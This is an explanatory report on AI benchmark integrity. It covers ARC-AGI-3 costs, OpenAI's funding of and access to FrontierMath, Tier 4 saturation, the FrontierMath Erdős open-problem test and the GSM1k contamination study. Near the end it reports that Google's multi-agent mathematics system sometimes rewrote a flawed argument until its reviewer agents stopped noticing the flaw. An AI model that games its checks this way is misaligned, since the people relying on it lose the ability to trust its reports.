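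The contradiction does not affect which submissions pass, since the 15-point margin applies in both directions, but it does affect how to interpret a gap. A higher public score is normal if the public games are easier, but suggests overfitting if they are harder.

ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit is also unclear. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize presumably made an exception, but neither the leaderboard nor the testing policy explains when it does so. Readers therefore can't rely on the limit and have to check the cost of each run.

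With the Standard harness, the most expensive runs did not score highest. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, at a cost of about $26,000, and 38.6% at medium effort, at a cost of about $48,000. A model that finishes a game in fewer moves makes fewer requests, and the savings can outweigh the cost of longer reasoning before each move. Raising the limit would not necessarily have raised the score.

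### The 2026 contest and what comes next

ARC Prize (2026) announced $2 million in prizes for its 2026 contest, divided between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Entrants compete on the fully private games and are welcome to use harnesses.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes the three teams that led the ARC-AGI-3 track at the end of June and shared $37,500. All three locally ran open models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer. The winner, The Duck by Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes Python code, runs it, makes a move and looks at the result. Like ARC Prize's July harness, The Duck deletes its oldest messages, but it can also store what it has learned about the game in a running Python session.

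Tufa Labs found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise. The team attributed its gains to better models and to presenting the games as images. Its account agrees with ARC Prize's view that human strategies written into a harness transfer poorly. The third-placed entrant reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict a program's contest ranking, as ARC Prize intended when it made the private games different. The second and last milestone closed on 30 September.

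In March, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that ARC Prize planned to release a new version of the benchmark each year, up to a fifth. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A game in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite end, and a program can count the moves needed to reach it. Neither of the new subjects has an obvious endpoint or measure like this, so it will be harder to announce a pass mark in advance.

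## Developer funding and access at FrontierMath and the ARC Prize

ARC Prize tries to keep its hidden tasks from every company it tests. OpenAI, however, had paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and it owned the problems and had most of the solutions when it announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. The public learned about the funding that day and about the extent of the access a month later. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can use a test's answers in other ways. Later checks were too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

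### The problems and their answers

Scientific American reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, hired the mathematician Elliot Glazer to work on FrontierMath in September 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, contains research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

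According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program then checks whether the answer is correct. The answer to one published problem was 281,718,171,540, which nobody would reach by guessing.

This makes marking easy and leaves little room for argument, but the program does not check the reasoning. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, found that OpenAI's models had solved them validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Marking by final answer also makes a leak more damaging, because a model that had memorised a twelve-digit number would get full credit. A test that required a proof would be harder to pass by recalling one line.

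### From the announcement to the clarification

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath paper in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to the fifth version of its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the contributing mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret.

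In January 2025, some critics complained that they doubted the score. Others were more concerned about consent, because some contributors might have refused to work for an AI developer. Mathematicians who worried about the dangers of advanced AI had hoped to help outsiders monitor it, but learned that they had also given a leading developer a tool for improving its models.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions, but would receive only the statements for a planned held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

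The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI told only some of them, and acknowledged that it should have been more systematic.

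The held-out set, which matters most for judging o3's score, was not ready when OpenAI announced the 25.2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI initially wrote as if the set already existed, but the clarification said that Epoch AI was still finalising it. Nobody could yet compare o3's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Critics asked for a written agreement, which would have made a breach riskier for OpenAI but no easier for an outsider to detect.

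### How access can help without training

A developer that never trains on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company has 20 versions, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a test with 180 problems, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

On average, the best of 20 independent results is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the company would choose a version that scored about 31%. That version would score 25% on new problems. In practice, the gain from choosing the best version would be smaller because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems.

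Access also lets a company try different prompts, lengths of reasoning and numbers of attempts, then report the combination that works best. Some of these settings would also help with other mathematics, but some of the gain would come from fitting them to these particular problems.

A company can also learn the style of the test from several hundred problems with solutions, which show the fields the authors favour, the methods they expect and the form the answers take. It could then pay mathematicians to write similar problems and train on those, without training on any FrontierMath problem. ARC Prize suspects the same kind of preparation on ARC-AGI-2, but here the company would have the real problems as a guide.

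The largest benefit of access might be better training methods rather than an inflated score. Researchers who have the problems and answers can test small experimental models every day and keep the training methods that work. A competitor without access has to build a comparable test or wait for Epoch AI to evaluate a finished model. The resulting progress in mathematics could be real, but the test would have helped one company achieve it.

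### OpenAI's denial

Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His denial covers more than the verbal agreement, because choosing a model version by its FrontierMath score would count as guiding development. The denial is plausible because Epoch AI was still recruiting for the project in September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December, which left little time for the problems to influence the model.

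OpenAI also has a reason to keep the test uncontaminated, since its own researchers need to know whether a new model is better at mathematics. But it still has a commercial incentive to announce a high score, and the denial covers only o1 and o3. The Decoder quoted Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying at the time that he believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

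### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025, in which the o3 available to customers scored about 10%. Several things had changed since December.

As on ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. The problems had changed as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The new problems could have been harder, but this cannot explain the whole difference if the larger set contains the smaller one. Solving 25.2% of 180 problems means solving about 45, and

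45 / 290 ≈ 16%.

A model that solved those 45 problems and failed every new one would still have scored well above 10%.

OpenAI had probably also used far more computation. Its December chart showed separate results for low and high computation. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports its author's understanding that o3 made six attempts per problem in the low setting and 1,000 in the high one, much as it had on ARC-AGI-1. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its own limit on the text a model could use per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because models kept running out. The limit in April would therefore have been about 100,000.

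Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini at high effort, solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or different problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

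The two sets of o3-mini results also differed in how much scores depended on problem difficulty. OpenAI reported 28% on Tier 3, close to the model's overall score. Epoch AI, testing o3-mini at medium effort, found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Exposure to the answers could make scores depend less on difficulty, as in OpenAI's results, because a memorised answer to a hard problem is as easy to repeat as any other. A better harness could have the same effect by helping most with long problems. The comparison mixes two effort levels, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

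The April result is evidence against simple memorisation in the released o3. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10% under Epoch AI's conditions, because it would not need a thousand attempts or a long chain of reasoning to repeat them. The result does not show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose versions or settings. It also neither confirms nor refutes the 25.2% score, because Epoch AI tested a different model and had no part in OpenAI's evaluation.

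### Problems that OpenAI could and could not see

Epoch AI later finished the held-out set and kept back part of Tier 4, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact numbers, which exclude the twelve problems Epoch AI has made public.

| Part of the test | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
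| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

"Held-out" therefore means different things in Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them or run a model on each one many times and take the most common answer. It received neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4.

The next table compares how often OpenAI's models solved each group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the GPT-5 Pro result, which counts a problem as solved if the model got it right in either of two runs. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the GPT-5.2 Pro result. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro follow from the percentages Epoch AI published.

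| Model | Part | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

If OpenAI had gained much from its access, its models should do better on the problems it could see than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they did worse. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting. That is correct, but an advantage of 10 or even 20 points could easily go undetected, because each held-out problem is worth 5 points and, for GPT-5.4 Pro, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 28 points either way.

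The Tier 4 groups may also differ in difficulty. If they were equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro and access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed only about 3% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figure is about 7%. The two results are not independent, because both models faced the same 48 problems, but they are some evidence that the held-out problems were easier. An easier held-out group could hide an advantage gained from access. For example, if the held-out problems were easy enough to add 40 points to a model's score and access added 10 points on the others, the model would still score 30 points higher on the held-out group, as GPT-5.4 Pro did.

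Epoch AI could separate the two effects by dividing a Google model's results in the same way. Google has no access to either group of solutions, so a Gemini model's scores would show which group is harder. If GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Gemini were much larger on the problems OpenAI could see, access would be the likely reason.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the 237 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions than on the 53 held-out problems, as would be expected if access gave an advantage. Epoch AI says that the difference is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the others. If access caused the entire 10-point gap, the model's overall score without it would have been about 42% instead of 50%, still far above the 2% that models scored before o3.

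These comparisons also used problems later found to contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. A model that reasons correctly gets no credit when the stored answer is wrong, so if one group of problems contained more errors than the other, its solve rate would be too low for reasons unrelated to access.

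The errors could also make a useful test for memorisation. A model that had learned the old solutions might repeat a wrong answer that correct reasoning would not produce. Epoch AI could compare how often OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers with how often models from companies that never had the solutions did. The comparison would be necessary because a model could make some of the same mistakes by itself.

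Each test also makes the held-out problems slightly less secret. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, it sent OpenAI's servers the statements of the Tier 4 problems, though not the solutions. Epoch AI avoids sending problems to a model's maker where it can. It tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider, Fireworks, to protect the data. Using another provider is possible only when a company lets others run its model.

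### ARC Prize's donors and safeguards

ARC Prize also takes money from companies whose models it tests. Its co-founders funded it at first, and individuals such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the software executives Dharmesh Shah and Aaron Levie later contributed. While it was building ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize announced donations from five frontier AI laboratories. It planned to spend the money on more and better games, the software that runs them, and helping researchers use the benchmark.

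ARC Prize's terms for sponsors differ from OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI on the points that matter most for a score. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize gives sponsors no privileged access to the private or semi-private tasks and no special influence over test design. It lists all donors publicly. Sponsors cannot delay an unfavourable result, because the foundation commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Donors must accept the same testing policy as everyone else.

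Board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models the foundation tests, including shares, advisory work and past or expected employment. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results.

ARC Prize also set up an academic panel to audit its methods. The original members were Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University; Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles; Melanie Mitchell; and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University. The foundation expected to add more members, but the current policy lists only three, and Van den Broeck is not among them. The board also consults the panel about exceptional claims and suspected violations of the rules.

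These safeguards address access better than financial dependence. A foundation that hopes for another donation has a reason to stay on good terms with its donors, whatever its policy. It also accepts free use of models from the companies it tests, which can be worth a lot to a small nonprofit, since a single run of GPT-6 Astra cost up to $49,791 at retail prices. Having five donors reduces the risk that the foundation will favour one of them, because the others would object. It offers less protection against an interest they share, such as a preference for tests on which their models will soon make impressive progress.

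When ARC Prize tests a company's model on the semi-private tasks, the tasks are sent to the company's servers, whether or not the company is a donor. The company must first sign a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it keeps no copy of the tasks or the model's replies once the model has answered. AI companies often keep customers' requests for a time, for example to look for misuse. If a company will not make an exception for a new model, the foundation can test that model only on the public tasks, even if paying customers can already use the model.

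This rule protects the tasks only if the company keeps its promise, since ARC Prize cannot inspect the servers. OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath has the same limitation. But a company would gain less by breaking the ARC Prize rule, because ARC Prize sends the tasks without their answers, while OpenAI already had the solutions to most of the FrontierMath problems.

### What independence would cost

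A test like FrontierMath is expensive because few people can write the problems. In job advertisements, Epoch AI offered roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, or $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems. Salaries and checking cost extra, and the errors found in 2026 suggest the benchmark needed more checking than it got. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

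The public probably gained from the deal if the alternative was no benchmark. Epoch AI kept the right to test any model and publish the results, including ones OpenAI would not have liked, such as o3's 10%. Epoch AI also published a low score for Grok 4, 2% on Tier 4, although xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. Connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score.

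However, the funding did not have to come with access to the solutions. An organiser can accept a company's money for most of a test and pay for a held-out part from other sources. At Epoch AI's advertised rates, 50 held-out problems would cost between $15,000 and $50,000 in authors' fees, but a set of that size would detect only large effects. For a 10-point gap like GPT-5.4 Pro's to be statistically significant, Epoch AI would need about 160 held-out problems alongside the 237 that OpenAI can see in full, and the fees would be $48,000 to $160,000.

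A larger held-out set leaves a developer with fewer problems for its own research, so the developer may offer less money for the test. Tier 4 shows that a larger held-out share need not prevent a deal. OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems by the January 2025 clarification, and Epoch AI holds out both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4.

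## The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4 and the move to unsolved problems

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved 3 of its 48 private problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By then Epoch AI was also testing models on problems that no mathematician had solved. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in one such set.

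### What Tier 4 was meant to measure

Scientific American reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the existing FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI then invited several dozen mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May to finish a harder set. Epoch AI (2025) told applicants that the problems would serve as "a yardstick on AI's progress towards autonomous research capability". Each participant had to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues to make it resistant to the methods AI systems were using.

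*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of the finished Tier 4 as 50 short research projects by professors and postdocs, some of which might stay "unsolved by AI for decades".

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań who wrote one of the problems, expected AI to saturate the tier much sooner. In September 2025 he told Research in Poland (2025) that this would take two to three years, and that a model able to do it would be "a truly good mathematician". He did not think any human could solve all 50 problems. But he also said that AI combines existing knowledge and cannot create new concepts, so people would still have to invent new mathematical ideas after AI saturated the tier.

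Other mathematicians disliked the whole approach. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) criticized it, using the Berkeley meeting as the main example, and warned of "a fundamental misunderstanding of the goals of research mathematics".

The way Epoch AI assembled the set also kept the first scores low. According to Research in Poland, the organisers tested proposed problems on advanced models, made them harder where necessary and discarded many. Scores on a test built this way start near zero even if some of its problems are only slightly beyond current models, so part of the later rise was likely to come quickly.

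### The scores from July 2025 to September 2026

Most of the scores below come from Epoch AI. The first is from Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). Claude Fable 5's score is from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, and Astra's is from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Some counts are calculated from published percentages.

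| Date | System | Version of the test | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Original | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 88% |
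| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

For two of the problems solved in March, models earned the same credit for very different work. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of ten extra runs. He called the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human, according to NDTV (2026), and wrote that he had curated the task for about 20 years. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, Epoch AI reports. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, so the solution was fair, but the problem needed less original work than its author had thought.

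### How Google's system reached 48%

The AI co-mathematician is a harness from Google DeepMind. It runs ordinary Gemini models, with no special training, and divides the work among many agents, each of which is a model with its own job:

1. A project coordinator sets goals and opens a separate workstream for each, several of which can run at once.
2. Another coordinator manages each workstream. It sends out agents that search the literature, write and run code, or try to prove a statement.
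3. Reviewer agents check the workstream's report. The coordinator revises it until all of them approve.
4. If the reviewers never approve, the workstream's coordinator reports the failure to the project coordinator, which can try another approach.

A mathematician normally works with the system through a chat window. For FrontierMath, the developers removed the conversation, set "solve the problem" as the only goal, and required a final answer within 48 hours. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

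Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the harness was based on, had scored 19% by itself, so the harness more than doubled its score. But Epoch AI's usual test stops a model after a million tokens, while Google's system had no limit on tokens or on calls to the model. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel branches, reviews and tools for the gain. They report no run of Gemini alone with the same budget, so it is unclear how much the extra computation would have achieved on its own.

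The tools clearly mattered on some problems. In Google's internal tests, the system turned a question about geometric tilings into a long list of true-or-false conditions, then used a program to search for a way to satisfy them all. Gemini on its own tried to answer the question with theory alone, which was far harder.

### The correction of June 2026

Epoch AI found errors across FrontierMath, including in 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. It corrected 12 of those problems and removed the other 7. People first checked the problems that AI had flagged.

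Scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts. The effect on Tier 4 could be large. If all 23 problems that the AI co-mathematician solved are still in the test, its score becomes

23 / 41 = 56%

without a single new solution. If it had also given the right answer to all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and received no credit for them, its score would be 35 of 41, or 85%. The apparent jump from 48% in May to 88% in June could therefore be mostly the result of the correction. The rise from 88% to 97.6% is easier to interpret, because both scores come from the corrected version.

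Outsiders could not have found most of these errors. On private problems, which are kept secret to prevent contamination, the public sees only a percentage score, which does not distinguish a model's mistake from a mistake in the stored answer. Very few people have the solutions, and checking even one can be slow; Naskręcki's runs to 13 dense pages. Anyone could, however, have found the mistake that Epoch AI noticed in January 2026, which was in the wording of a public problem. Several models turned out to have answered that question correctly as printed.

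Using AI to look for errors introduces its own bias, because a model can most easily spot wrong answers to problems it can solve. Mistakes in harder problems are therefore more likely to survive. Astra's result suggests that few did. It matched the answer key on 40 of 41 problems, and a model that reasons correctly would hardly ever arrive at the same large number as a faulty key. QbitAI adds that Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

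OpenAI's access to many of the solutions cannot explain the score either. At least 13 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld from the company must have remained after seven problems were removed, and Astra missed at most one of them. Earlier tests had sent the statements of these problems to OpenAI's servers, but Astra or its developers had to work out the answers unless Epoch AI has since shared them.

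### Tests made of unsolved problems

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that was still unsolved when its training ended, and the organiser has no answer key to sell, leak or get wrong. But the organiser then needs another way to mark the work.

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's first test of this kind, mathematicians chose questions whose answer is an object that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of them and models from Google and Anthropic could solve it too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes serious limits of this format. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object. Some of the objects may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable for that reason.

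Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their test, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a program can check every step.

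The oldest of the conjectures dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two have this property:

1, 2, 4, ..., 2ⁿ⁻¹

The largest number in this set is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not shrink towards zero. Astra disproved the conjecture by finding a way to make the fraction as small as one likes.

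### What $300 and $220,000 bought

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At this rate, a solution costs about $10,000, including failed attempts.

Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture did not count because it cost $405, and Epoch AI later discarded any solution that had cost more than $300. Epoch AI had tested a pre-release version without knowing its prices, so it set the spending limit using the prices of an older model that cost about half as much. As a result, Astra spent well over $500 on each of the other 65 problems, but it still failed to solve them.

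Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the 1931 conjecture) | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Adamczewski and Bloom take this as a sign that more spending finds more solutions. It did for three problems, but Epoch AI's 172 completed attempts on 56 others all failed. Astra solved two of the problems every time, and a few more attempts at this scale made no difference for most of the rest.

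By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. TNW reports that OpenAI had not released the model that produced them. These solutions are not scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's list does not show how many attempts they took or how much they cost.

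### The targeting that remains

Companies have often reported the open problems their models solved without saying how many the models had tried. A fixed list prevents this, but whoever writes it still has a lot of influence over the scores. Seven of Bloom's conjectures are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. He thinks it unlikely, but possible, that one new insight would solve all seven. A model that happened to be good at this topic would then gain ten percentage points.

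An unsolved problem may also be easier than it looks. After an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem, the mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that it was "maybe easier than expected", because the people who had tried it had all started in the same wrong direction (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, since many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He therefore favoured problems that mathematicians had studied heavily. Such problems are less likely to have an easy solution, but some still might.

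The fixed budget lets readers compare models fairly, but it applies only to Epoch AI's own runs. In its own runs, a company can spend any amount on a problem and have a program check each attempt. The Lean checker is free, but Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs for Open Problems. Its *FrontierMath* page on Open Problems listed only OpenAI as a buyer.

Developers can also train models specifically to write proofs in Lean. Translating a known proof into Lean can take a great deal of work. An OpenAI model's solution to a famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Practice in Lean could therefore raise a model's score without making it better at finding proofs. A score can also understate a model's ability, because a model that finds a correct argument gets no credit if it cannot translate it into Lean in time.

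A leak is still possible, because "unsolved" means only that nobody has published a solution. A company could solve a problem privately and train its next model on the proof, and the model would then seem to have discovered it. There is no evidence that any company has done this. Published solutions are a more certain difficulty, because once later models have trained on them, Epoch AI can compare those models fairly only on the remaining problems, already down from 68 to 51.

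### How far the gains reach

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work these results cover. Bloom calls AI's solutions to three famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment in the ability of AI to conduct meaningful mathematical research". Naskręcki wrote that he had gained a tool that understands his idea as well as the top experts in the field do.

The mathematician Daniel Litt has been more cautious. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he compared the open problems that AI had solved so far to easy or middling questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That comparison is out of date if Bloom is right about the three famous problems. Another of Litt's points, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, still stands. In his own research, he finds it much harder to discover which intermediate statements to prove than to prove them.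 Neither FrontierMath Erdős nor Tier 4 measures this skill, because FrontierMath Erdős supplies the statement and Tier 4 supplied the question.

Some evidence suggests that the gains do not depend on automatic marking. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project whose organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees judged the written proofs, partly on novelty and exposition, and passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems.

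All of this work is in mathematics, where experts usually come to agree on whether a proof is correct. The closest evidence about less orderly work comes from Google's system. Zheng and colleagues found that when it met an unexpected difficulty during many hours of independent work, it was far worse than a person at judging what to do next. They also found that when an agent could not repair a flawed argument, it sometimes rewrote the argument until the reviewer agents no longer noticed the flaw. Lean would have rejected such a proof, but most work outside mathematics and programming has no equivalent of Lean.

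The system was more useful when an expert worked with it. The mathematician Marc Lackenby tried it on an open question in group theory and read a proof that one of the reviewer agents had rejected. He saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof.

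## How to tell general progress from progress on the test

Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on, but they can check whether a high score carries over to anything else. Researchers have written new questions for old tests, audited the existing questions, and compared models' scores on one test with their scores on many others.

### New questions in an old format

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school-mathematics word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95% of the test questions, which had been public for about three years. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wanted to know how much of this was memory. They commissioned a close copy, GSM1k, and kept it private:

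1. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. They used no language models.
2. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further quality check, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained.
3. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

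A lower score on the copy suggests overfitting only if the copy is no harder than the original. When 19 people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the copy may be slightly easier.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on the original test. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Chance can move a score of 80% on 1,205 problems by about two points either way, which could explain the small gaps but not the large ones.

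A model whose score dropped could still be capable. Phi-2's score fell 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need remembered answers. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a strong model can show no gap even if its training data included test questions.

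Overfitting had causes besides leaked questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger gaps. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps without assigning the text an especially high probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit by collecting similar training problems or by releasing whichever version scores best. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because if many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit it.

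GSM1k can detect only part of the progress that is specific to the test, because it keeps the format of GSM8K. A developer who trained a model on a million fresh word problems might raise both scores equally, leaving no gap between them. Comparing scores on FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had and had not seen has the same limitation.

### Changed tasks and recited answers

A stricter check changes what the task requires, as Elazar and colleagues did with the Winograd schemas. Lo and Lo built MaxxBench by altering the instructions or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. An altered task might require lowercase filenames. They found that such changes sharply reduced many systems' scores.

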